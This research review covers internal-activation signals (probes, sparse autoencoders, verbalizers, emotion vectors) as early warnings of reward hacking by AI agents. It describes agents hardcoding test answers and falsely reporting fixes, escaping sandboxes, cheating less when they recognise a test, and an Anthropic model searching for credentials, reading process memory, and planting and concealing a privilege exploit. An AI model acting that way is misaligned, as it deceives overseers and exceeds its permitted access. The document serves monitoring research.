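# Internal progress signals during multi-step exploits as early warnings of reward hacking

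## Reward hacking in several steps, and what can be read inside a model

An AI system hacks its reward when it scores well on the measure used to judge a task without doing the task as intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a program makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward has a loophole, training strengthens the use of the loophole along with the skill. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, define reward hacking as exploiting a misspecified objective to get high reward without meeting the intended goal. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. This description applies more widely, because an agent working for a customer receives no reward but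 still faces checks that it can cheat.

Researchers call the imperfect score the proxy reward, and a fuller score that represents the real goal the gold reward. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily hardcode the answers to the test cases or edit the test files. The tests the agent can access are the proxy. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, are closer to the gold reward but still imperfect, as they added little to the detection of hacks. A language model judge did very well on the unambiguous cases. The gap between the two rewards can be wide. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and found that they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time.

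The systems discussed here are agents, which are language models working in a loop. The model writes some reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. One attempt at a task, with all its reasoning, actions and tool results, is a run. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes 169 runs by research agents, collected at Meta, each of which contains reward hacking. The average run has 264 shell commands, and the median number of cheating commands is one. Meta asked several models to identify the cheating commands, and the best reached an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of flagged commands that are cheating with the share of cheating commands that are flagged).

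However, a single cheating command usually follows earlier steps. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, built tasks that need a sequence of tool calls and offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from metadata near the task, or tampering with the evaluation functions. In the most notorious case so far, in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked the company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. An exploit that takes this much preparation leaves time for a warning, if some signal can provide one.

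### An invented run

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a small library that reads dates in many formats. The agent can run 40 tests. The company withholds another 200 dates from the agent to use as its gold measure.

In turn 1 the agent runs the tests and 12 fail. Over turns 2 to 5 it rewrites the parser, and the failures fall to 3, all of them about time zones. The library would now read 184 of the 200 held-out dates correctly. The agent makes two more repairs in turns 6 and 7, but the same three tests fail. In turn 8 it stops reasoning about time zones and starts reasoning about how the grader checks the answers, and it lists the folders around the project. In turn 9 it opens a grading folder that the task gives it no reason to open, and finds a file of inputs with their expected outputs. In turn 10 it adds a few lines to the parser that recognise the inputs from the three failing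 tests and return the stored answers. In turn 11 all 40 tests pass. In turn 12 the agent reports that it has fixed time-zone handling. The proxy has risen from 37 to 40, but the gold measure is still 184.

The exploit is complete in turn 11, so a warning in turn 12 can only get the score thrown out. Turn 10 is the last chance to prevent the exploit, and a monitor would have to act while the model is still writing the offending lines. A warning in turn 9 would leave more time, because the agent has reached an illicit subgoal (an intermediate step that serves the cheat and not the task) but has not yet used what it found. Turn 8 is earlier still but much harder to judge, because many honest programmers who are stuck on a failing test look at how the test works.

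Two kinds of internal signal might appear in such a run. A progress signal is a pattern inside the model that rises or falls as the model gets nearer to or further from a goal, legitimate or not. It would rise during turns 2 to 5, fall in turns 6 and 7, and rise again in turn 9, when the agent has come much closer to a perfect score although no more tests pass. A transgression signal is a pattern tied to rule-breaking, risk or concealment, regardless of progress. It would stay flat through the honest work and rise around turn 8 or 9. The progress signal alone cannot separate the honest success of turn 5 from the discovery in turn 9, since both bring the goal nearer. The transgression signal can miss an exploit, because it depends on the model representing its action as wrong.

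There is some reason to think that models register that an exploit is unwanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, described systems that exploited bugs in scoring code but, when asked, disavowed cheating and showed awareness that users did not want it. So the network can produce the relevant knowledge on request, but only examining its internals can settle whether that knowledge is active during the exploit.

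### How often current models cheat

The hack rate is the share of runs that contain reward hacking. The broadest public comparison of hack rates for late 2026 is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour. It covers 20 models and averages the hack rate over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Faisal gives further results from the same test.

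| Model | Developer | Hack rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | Faisal |
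| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | Faisal |

The newest models do better than their predecessors. Anthropic's Opus line fell from 14.1% to 4.1% in one release, and every Gemini 4 model scored below 20%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored above 60%. The ranking among the best models is less certain, since the interval around Opus 5.5's 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Other tests give much higher figures. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The same month, Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, whereas earlier audits of a similar benchmark had found it in 0.3% of logs or 3.4% of successful runs. The difference must come partly from how thoroughly the auditors looked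 (Kouremetis had all 1,518 runs audited individually) and partly from what they counted as cheating. Kouremetis's baseline prompt did not forbid searching the web for a published solution. A stricter prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it raised the rate for four models.

Whether a run counts as a hack sometimes depends on how the instructions are interpreted. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess in a test of "your ability", with a chess engine available. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a file that defined the model's own ability as what it can work out from its own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of 5 games. Five games is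 a small sample, but if a model thinks a tool is allowed, its run may well contain a progress signal and no transgression signal. Anyone who labels that run a hack will then wrongly count the absence of a transgression signal as a detector error.

A model may also behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Many of these measurements rely on honeypots, which are realistic opportunities to misbehave that researchers plant. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper on honeypots for scheming (covert action on a misaligned goal), found that models which recognise the test usually scheme less, with notable exceptions. The clearest result for plain cheating comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs in a honeypot. Adding a line at the top of the prompt, stating that the environment belonged to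 a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced this to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tried one sentence in one environment. Still, it complicates the good news. Across a wider set of honeypots Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, and peralice at first suspected that even the 10% came from faulty graders. On a closer look the model had been misreporting its own solutions, claiming numbers that differed from those in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, which nobody had built as a trap. Some of the measured improvement may therefore be better recognition of traps. How much is unknown, and the Gray Swan figures cannot settle it.

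### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for every token, which is a vector of typically several thousand numbers. When the agent in the invented run reads the name of the answer file in turn 9, the model computes an activation for each token in that name at layer 1, another at layer 2, and so on. A toy activation with only three numbers might be *a* = (0.2, −1.1, 0.7).

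The simplest reading tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from runs they have labelled, say as hacking or honest, and fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that the score σ(*w* · *a* + *b*) is near 1 for hacking and near 0 for honest work. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. With *w* = (1, −1, 2) and *b* = −2, the toy activation gives 0.2 + 1.1 + 1.4 − 2 = 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67. A probe takes little enough compute to apply to every token. However, it learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, so if the hacking runs mention test files more often, it may detect test files instead of hacking.

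A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations as a weighted sum, *a* ≈ *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where *c* is a constant vector, each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* is a strength of zero or more. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, so nearly all of the *f*'s are zero for any one token. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts on which it fires. One that fires on leaked exam papers, answer keys and code that opens files of expected outputs might be labelled "answer key", and it would presumably also fire in turn 9. The label is still a guess based on examples, and the feature may also fire on texts that nobody looked at.

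An activation verbalizer is a language model, often a copy of the one under study, trained to take an activation as input and answer questions about it in words. Given the activation from turn 8 and asked what the model is doing, it might produce "looking for the place where answers are checked". Such a description can mention things that nobody thought to build a probe for. But a verbalizer can also produce fluent text with no basis in the activation, and it is harder to set a threshold on a sentence than on a number.

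All three tools show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering. While the model runs, they either add a direction *v* to the activations, replacing *a* with *a* + α*v*, or remove the part of *a* that lies along *v*, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. If the agent opens the grading folder in 20 of 100 runs without steering, and in 45 of 100 when researchers add the "answer key" direction from turn 6 onward, then the direction has some influence on the search. Too large an α damages the model's output generally, so a fair experiment also adds a random direction of the same size and compares the results.

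Developers already use internal readouts in safety testing, though on finished runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly a given internal state appeared. A score of 6 or more means the readouts tie the state to a concrete choice. Awareness of being tested reached that level in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect of this awareness on behaviour. peralice's experiment with an added sentence measures both for Fable 5.2, in one small setting.

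### Scoring a warning

A detector gives each run a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that set off the alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hacking run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

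Suppose two hacking runs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one hack and one honest run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 catches both hacks but flags one of the three honest runs, a false-positive rate of 33%. A threshold of 0.8 flags no honest runs but misses one hack. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so it is a poor guide to how many hacks a detector would miss and how many honest runs it would flag in use.

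AUROC does not measure timing. Lead time is the number of tokens, turns or training steps between a warning and the event it warns of. In the invented run, an alarm in turn 9 has a lead time of two turns. A detector whose score jumps only in turn 12, as the agent writes its false report, could reach an AUROC of 1 over whole runs and still be useless for prevention. The choice of honest runs also matters. The agent was stuck before it cheated, so a detector trained only on hacks and smooth successes may have learned to recognise being stuck rather than hacking.

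### Within one run and across training

The discussion so far covers warnings within a single run. The network's weights stay fixed, and the monitor reads activations as the model generates tokens. The response is limited to that run, and may be to pause the agent, block a command or call a person. The warning must come before the exploit is complete, and there may be a few turns or a few hundred tokens in which to act.

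A warning across training concerns a different event, the point at which hacking becomes common. During reinforcement learning, the weights change after every batch of runs. At first, an exploit may turn up by accident in one run out of several hundred. Because it earns a high score, the update makes it a little more likely, and the hack rate can climb until cheating is the usual way of doing the task. If a measurement gives a warning at training step 300 and the hack rate passes 10% at step 800, the lead time is 500 steps, which is long enough to repair the grader or go back to an earlier version of the model. The consequences can also extend beyond the one task, as Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misalignment.

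A detector that fires too late to stop a hack in one run can still give early warning during training. A probe that fires only while the agent writes the stored answers into the parser leaves almost no time to intervene in that run. But if it fires in one run out of 500 at training step 300, the people in charge of training have ample notice. Training also changes the model, so a direction fitted at the start may no longer have the same meaning 800 steps later. If the probe's score becomes part of the reward, the model may learn to hack without setting it off.

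## How agents represent progress on ordinary tasks

In the invented run, we assumed that the agent contains a progress signal. Ordinary tasks are the best place to check whether real models have one, because they involve no dispute about what counts as a hack. They also show how easily other properties of a run can be mistaken for progress.

Reinforcement learning supplies a definition. The value of a state is the reward an agent can expect if it carries on from there in its usual way,

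V(*s*ₜ) = E[*r* | *s*ₜ],

where *s*ₜ is everything in the run up to step *t*, and *r* is 1 if the run ends in success and 0 if it fails. If 6 of 20 continuations from turn 7 would succeed, the value there is about 0.3. Progress is then a change in value. The difference δₜ = V(*s*ₜ) − V(*s*ₜ₋₁), known as the temporal-difference error, is positive when a step leaves the agent better off than before. A discovery that lifts the value from 0.3 to 0.8 has a δ of +0.5.

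Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for both value and δ in models that answer reasoning problems without tools. They trained a small network to predict value from activations, then discarded its inputs until fewer than 1% of the activation's coordinates remained, and the predictions hardly got worse. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons. A second group, which they call dopamine neurons, tracks δ. In their examples, the activity of these neurons peaks when the model finds a critical logical step and dips when it makes a mistake.

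Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. This left recall of facts largely unaffected, and zeroing random neurons instead made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with coordinates that have large activations. Zeroing those coordinates could ruin the model's reasoning regardless of what they encode.

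### Labelling each step

Agents usually receive their reward at the end of a run, so the steps before it have no labels. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) constructed labels for these steps. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an old and fairly small open model, on expert demonstrations in two text-based worlds, ScienceWorld, where the tasks are school science experiments, and ALFWorld, where they are household chores. At each step they let the agent finish the task several times from that point and averaged the final rewards. This average, *r*ₜ, estimates the value.

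They then turned *r*ₜ into a label by conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new case is compared with a reference set. One reference set held successful steps and the other held failing steps. Among successes a low reward is unusual, so the measure of unusualness is 1 − *r*ₜ. Among failures it is *r*ₜ itself. Each comparison gives a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of reference steps at least as unusual) / (1 + number of reference steps).

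A step counts as a success if its p-value is at least 0.1 among the successes and below 0.1 among the failures. It counts as a failure in the reverse case. Suppose each reference set has 19 steps and a new step has *r*ₜ = 0.8. If 7 of the successful steps had rewards of 0.8 or less, the new step's p-value among the successes is 8/20 = 0.4. If no failing step reached 0.8, its p-value among the failures is 1/20 = 0.05, so it counts as a success. A step with *r*ₜ = 0.5 might well have a p-value of 0.2 in both sets, leaving it unlabelled. The thresholds limit each kind of labelling error to 10%.

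A separate linear probe for each layer and step number reads the activation at the last token of the run so far. In ScienceWorld, the probes classified between 83% and 100% of steps correctly on familiar kinds of task, and between 73% and 100% on unfamiliar kinds, apart from one result of 50%. In ALFWorld, accuracy was 95% at step 2 and between 60% and 90% afterwards. Kaur and colleagues suggest that ScienceWorld is easier because it gives partial credit for sub-goals, which makes *r*ₜ more precise.

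These figures are high but somewhat doubtful. The labelling rule excludes ambiguous steps, where probes would be most useful to a monitor. The test sets also seem to have been tiny, since every accuracy in ALFWorld is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if each probe were tested on 20 steps. In ScienceWorld, one probe has an accuracy of 100% but an F1 score of 0.67 on the same familiar tasks. These cannot both be right, and the F1 scores for familiar and unfamiliar tasks may have been swapped.

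Surprisingly, the probes do best near the start. In ScienceWorld, the agent only replies "OK" to its instructions at step 1, yet every reported probe is 100% accurate at step 2. A probe could do well this early by recognising which tasks the agent usually completes.

### Reading the state of a program

Progress is more concrete for coding agents, because researchers can save each version of a program and test it. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) did this in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* for 22,714 runs by two mid-sized open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The tasks came from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. After every edit, they recorded whether the code parsed, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the edit had broken a test that used to pass. They trained linear probes to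 predict these four properties from the models' activations, and kept all runs of the same task together in either the training or the test data.

The probes for passing all tests reached an AUROC of up to 0.83, and those for fewer failing tests reached 0.84. Middle layers gave the best results. Probes trained on shuffled labels fell to 0.50, which is chance level, so the results were not an artifact of the method. The probe for parsing did poorly on the benchmark's Verified version, where the outcome varied little because more than 92% of program versions parsed.

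Silva and colleagues also asked whether activations predict the program's future state. For Laguna, the AUROC for passing all tests on the Verified tasks fell from about 0.77 at the current step to 0.55 when the probe predicted 25 steps ahead. On the harder Pro version, it fell from 0.82 to 0.65 over the same range and was still about 0.60 at 50 steps. They call this predictive range the agent's latent programming horizon, and interpret it as a sign that the model represents programs it has not yet written.

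Some of the probe's accuracy at predicting later steps may simply reflect how rarely the program changes. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run had only two edits in 52 steps, so a program that fails its tests now will often be unchanged many steps later. A probe that had learned which repairs are hard would also show the weak signal that persists at 50 steps. Even the probe's reading of the current state may be less useful than it looks, because an agent that has just run the tests has the results in its context, and an activation that repeats them adds no information beyond the log.

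### How difficulty passes for progress

Most of these studies share a weakness in how they compute AUROC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two repairs to Django, a web framework. The same agent tried each repair ten times, completing one nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore what happens in the runs and give every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9.

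The 10 failures and 10 successes make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks the pair correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task, so they tie and count half. In the remaining pair, the failure is on the easy task and the success is on the hard one, so the ranking is wrong. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but within either task it is 0.5 because the predictor gives every run of the same task the same score.

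In general,

A(pooled) = *w* · A(within) + (1 − *w*) · A(cross),

where A(within) is the AUROC over pairs of runs from the same task, A(cross) is the AUROC over pairs from different tasks, and *w* is the share of pairs from the same task. In the Django example *w* is 0.18. In the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined it was below 0.0007, so the pooled figure was almost entirely a comparison between tasks (and, in data from several agents, between models). If a study has only one run per task, *w* is zero, and its AUROC cannot show whether a detector recognises anything about the run itself.

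This affects the most direct attempt to measure an agent's confidence from changes in its internal state. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) ran three open coding models on interactive tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. Their first method compares activations at successive points in a run, such as the end of the reasoning, the end of the action and the arrival of feedback. For each pair of neighbouring activations, *h*ₜ and *h*ₜ₊₁, it measures the change of direction as 1 − cos(*h*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁) and the relative size of the change. It also measures how directly the activations travel from start to finish. A logistic model predicts success from 28 such features. The second method fits a probe to the average activation at the end of each action and ignores changes between activations.

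The movement method had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.79, and the action method between 0.65 and 0.84. One of the two performed best in each of the nine combinations of model and task type. The movement features beat a baseline built from token probabilities in only five of the nine, while the action method's averages beat it in eight. The content of an activation when the agent acts seems to matter more than how far the activation has moved, and that content probably includes the nature of the task. Each model attempted each task once, with no randomness in its choice of tokens, so the results cannot distinguish confidence in that run from recognition of an easy task. Both methods also summarise the complete run, so the results don't show how early either could give a warning.

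Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separated differences between math problems from differences between attempts at the same problem, using 128 problems with 256 attempts at each. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of an answer. Over all the problems, its AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. When it compared attempts at the same problem, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, its AUROC was 0.496, about chance, and it stayed at chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens. Scoring each attempt by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.981 over all the problems, without using the attempt's text.

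Some information about individual attempts remained. When Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training the probe, the AUROC within problems rose to 0.556 at 32 tokens. The stronger signals came from three problems with few failures. In two of them, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had skipped the reasoning, which a monitor could have detected from the text.

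The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Doomed from the Start* (2026), in which Ruan, Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict failure from the first rounds of a crafting game and a simulated web shop, and stopped runs that looked likely to fail. Their best system saved 60.2% of generated tokens while aiming to let 90% of successful runs finish. In the first round, the probes matched or beat the best score that simple behavioural features reached two or three rounds later. But the AUROCs pool runs from different tasks, and a system can save many tokens by giving up early on hard tasks. That is useful to a company paying for computation, but much less useful to a monitor that has to decide whether a particular attempt at a given task has started to go wrong.

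### What remains after length

Run length can also confound a progress probe, because activations carry information about their position in the text and the probe can learn to count turns. In turns 2 to 5 of the invented run, a turn counter would look the same as a progress signal. The two would differ only in turns 6 and 7, when the test results stop changing. Between tasks, the number of tokens an agent has used by turn 3 may also reflect the size and difficulty of the repair.

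To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used coding runs published by Silva and colleagues, which include ten attempts by each model at each of 500 tasks. They cut the runs off after the agent's turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, took the last token's activations from four layers, and trained linear probes on them to predict whether the run would fail. Their baseline used only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns.

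Over all tasks, the three-number baseline beat the best probe on Laguna's activations at every cut, by 0.071, 0.093, 0.055 and 0.029 AUROC. When runs of the same task were compared, the baseline dropped to 0.502 or 0.503. The probes did barely better, averaging 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, though one Qwen configuration reached 0.551. The activations did contain plenty of other information, since linear readouts accounted for up to 98% of the variation in run length and could identify the repository almost perfectly. The probes were also capable of finding an outcome signal, because they reached an AUROC of 1 when one was planted.

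The null result has limits. The Laguna data are large enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but 0.53 remains possible. The researchers also excluded Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens to save memory, and long runs may differ. Finally, the null result concerns predicting the eventual outcome from the first ten turns, whereas Silva and colleagues read whether the current program passes its tests throughout the run. Nobody has yet repeated their measurement within tasks. It may well hold up better, particularly after the agent has seen test results.

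Signals from the agent's visible behaviour become stronger with time. The table gives results for a larger set of about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama models. The predictors in the first four rows use features such as message lengths, errors and repeated actions. The predictor in the last row uses only the failure rate of each model on each task.

| Information available | AUROC over all tasks | AUROC within tasks |
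|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate only, no view of the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could distort the trend. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed only the runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In a second large collection of runs, from a stronger model, it stayed at chance throughout. In a third collection, which covered 17 models, failures were harder to predict the more capable the model was. The weakest model had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. This may explain part of the disagreement with Ruan and colleagues, whose agents had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. It also suggests that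 the same method would work poorly for monitoring frontier models.

Where a study cuts each run can also inflate its results. Some studies test a detector after a set fraction of each run, such as the first quarter. A live monitor can't do this because the run's final length isn't known yet. For one published detector, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.630 at the quarter mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn that exposed about as much of the run. Using only the run's final length as the predictor gave 0.614.

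### From progress to the next action

Comparing two actions in the same situation avoids both problems, because the task and the length of the run are the same for both. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Represented but Not Used* for three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the first environment, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles. It sees only the neighbouring cells, and the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. The value of a move is the negative of the shortest remaining distance to the goal on the map known at that moment. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the agent had chosen. In the second environment, a simulated web shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product from 40 sampled continuations.

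The probes identified the better action far more often than the agents chose it. In the grid, the probe was right and the agent wrong at 34.2% to 58.3% of decision points, depending on the model, and the reverse happened at no more than 1.8%. In the web shop, only the probe was right at 39.8% to 43.9% of decision points, and only the agent was right at 8.3% to 12.7%. The grid probes also did well when the agent had to detour around a known obstacle, so they had not just learned the direction of the goal.

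This is better evidence of something like value inside an agent than the early failure probes provide. It does not show that the model had worked out the right move and then ignored it, because the probe was trained on correct answers and may combine information that the model never combines when it acts. In line with that doubt, adding the probe's direction to the activations had small and inconsistent effects on the agent's choices. A different direction, fitted to the changes in activation that accompany natural differences in value, shifted those choices more reliably and raised the largest model's average reward in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

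Small networks show a similar gap between what a probe can read and what controls behaviour. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks from scratch to imitate agents that visit coloured locations in a set order. In a grid world, linear probes could identify the current subgoal from the middle layers onward and did best near the output, but interventions that sent the agent to a chosen subgoal worked best in the middle layers. The result makes it plausible that a larger model also represents its current subgoal, which for a cheating agent might be to find the answer file. However, these networks were trained only on a few navigation tasks.

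A progress signal is therefore a weak guide to what an agent will do next. At the end of turn 7 in the invented run, a reliable signal would be low because two repairs have failed. The agent might then try a third repair, report honestly that three tests still fail, or look for the grader, and a low signal is compatible with all three. Even if a monitor could rank these options by value, it could not assume that the agent would take the highest, because Luo's agents often did not. If agents cheat more on tasks they cannot complete honestly, a measure of difficulty would help a company decide which tasks to watch, but it would be much the same for every run of a task, including the honest ones.

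Progress signals may also differ in which goal they track. When the agent finds the stored answers in turn 9, the output of a probe trained to predict the visible tests should rise, while the output of one trained on the held-out dates should stay the same. The two scores mostly rise and fall together in honest runs, so a probe trained on those runs could have learned either one. Determining which it learned requires recordings of progress features during actual exploits.

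## What was recorded inside models during workarounds and exploits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains such recordings. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Before that, Anthropic's staff used early versions for coding, and a few dozen significant incidents occurred. Company researchers studied the activations from some of these sessions and from some training runs.

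Not every case is reward hacking, since an employee who asks for a bug fix may have no test for the model to game. But in these cases, as in the invented run, the direct way of doing the task fails, and the model looks for another way and finds one it should not use.

The researchers read the activations with a sparse autoencoder, an activation verbalizer and a set of emotion vectors. They made each emotion vector by running the model on stories whose characters feel that emotion and taking the direction that distinguishes those activations from others. A high reading for "desperate" means the concept of desperation is active. It does not show that the model feels anything, and the desperation may be the user's or a fictional character's.

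### A search for credentials

In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the fix with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied that it had managed before. The model then inspected its supervising process, searched the file system for access tokens, read the source code that handles credentials, and finally tried to extract tokens from the supervising process's live memory.

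A "reward-discovery" feature, which fires on phrases like "jackpot", grew stronger as the model had partial successes, as a progress signal should. Other features were failure signals, which rise when attempts fail. One that Anthropic describes as "persist after failure" fired after each error of a certain type, and features for fallback methods and changes of approach fired alongside it up to the final escalation. A failure signal is not simply the inverse of a progress signal, because an agent can fail at one step while the search as a whole gets closer to its target. Both kinds of signal were active in this session.

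A feature for security risks and data leaks fired at the start of the search, when the model first inspected the supervising process, and intensified during the memory scan. A feature for unsafe code fired on and off throughout the session and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading the memory. These signals could have given a monitor some warning of the most serious step, though Anthropic reports no signal from before the search began.

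It is less clear how useful the warning would have been. Anthropic found evidence that the model represented its actions as risky, but no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. An engineer's assistant with permission to repair the credential system would write similar code and might activate the same features. A command filter could also have caught the search at its first step without access to activations, since the log shows which process the model inspected.

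### Excitement before an exploit

The closest parallel to turn 9 of the invented run comes from a session in which the model needed to edit files but lacked permission. After a long search, it found a way to plant code in a configuration file and have it run with privileges the model should not have had. As it worked out the plan, the verbalizer's outputs became increasingly excited, including "This is getting interesting!" and "This is the EXPLOIT CHAIN!" The exploit had not yet run, so if the verbalizer was right, the excitement arose at the prospect of success.

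Anthropic gives no readings from honest breakthroughs for comparison, and finding the cause of a stubborn bug might well produce similar phrases. This discovery also activated features for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware, which an ordinary repair presumably would not. But the model's description of its method included the word "sneaky", so a monitor that read only the text could also have noticed something suspicious.

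When the model began to hide the exploit, its activations gave evidence of concealment that its written explanation did not. It had designed the code to disable itself after running, and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, a plausible reason that a reviewer might have accepted. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired as the model wrote the line that activated the exploit. Features for strategic manipulation fired as it ran the cleanup commands, and the verbalizer described this step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

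Anthropic also compared groups of sessions, which is better evidence than a single case. In one group, the model had done something destructive without adequate permission, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. The researchers compared activations from the turns just before the destructive command with activations from similar sessions in which the model stopped to think instead. On average, vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" were more active before the destructive command, while vectors for negative emotions and for careful personality types such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" were less active.

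This difference appeared before the act, but a difference between averages does not show how much the two groups overlap. Anthropic reports neither an AUROC nor a false-positive rate for it. Calm may also reflect quick action rather than progress, which would fit the researchers' finding that deliberation made destructive actions less likely.

### How desperation rises and falls

Failure signals are clearest in two long runs that Anthropic traced with emotion vectors. In the first, the task was to prove an unprovable algebraic inequality. The model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified, but attempted a genuine proof anyway. The "desperate" vector rose steadily and stayed high while the model said it was giving up but kept trying. The vector dropped when the model committed to proving only a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero. The model went over this approach 56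 times, and the vector spiked again when the model briefly doubted the approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose towards the end, as the model confidently presented a final proof that was wrong.

This run offers some evidence that such signals follow the proxy rather than the gold reward. The desperation fell when the model chose the trivial case, which gave it something to submit but brought it no closer to a proof of the full inequality. The signal therefore seems to have followed the prospect of finishing. The evidence is weak because no real proof was possible, so the run contains no true progress to compare with. The model may also have convinced itself that the trivial case was all the problem required.

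The drop makes desperation difficult to use as a warning. A monitor that raises an alarm when desperation is high will do so during the honest attempt and stop just as the model adopts the substitute. Raising the alarm on a sudden fall instead could flag an honest solution, since success also ends the frustration.

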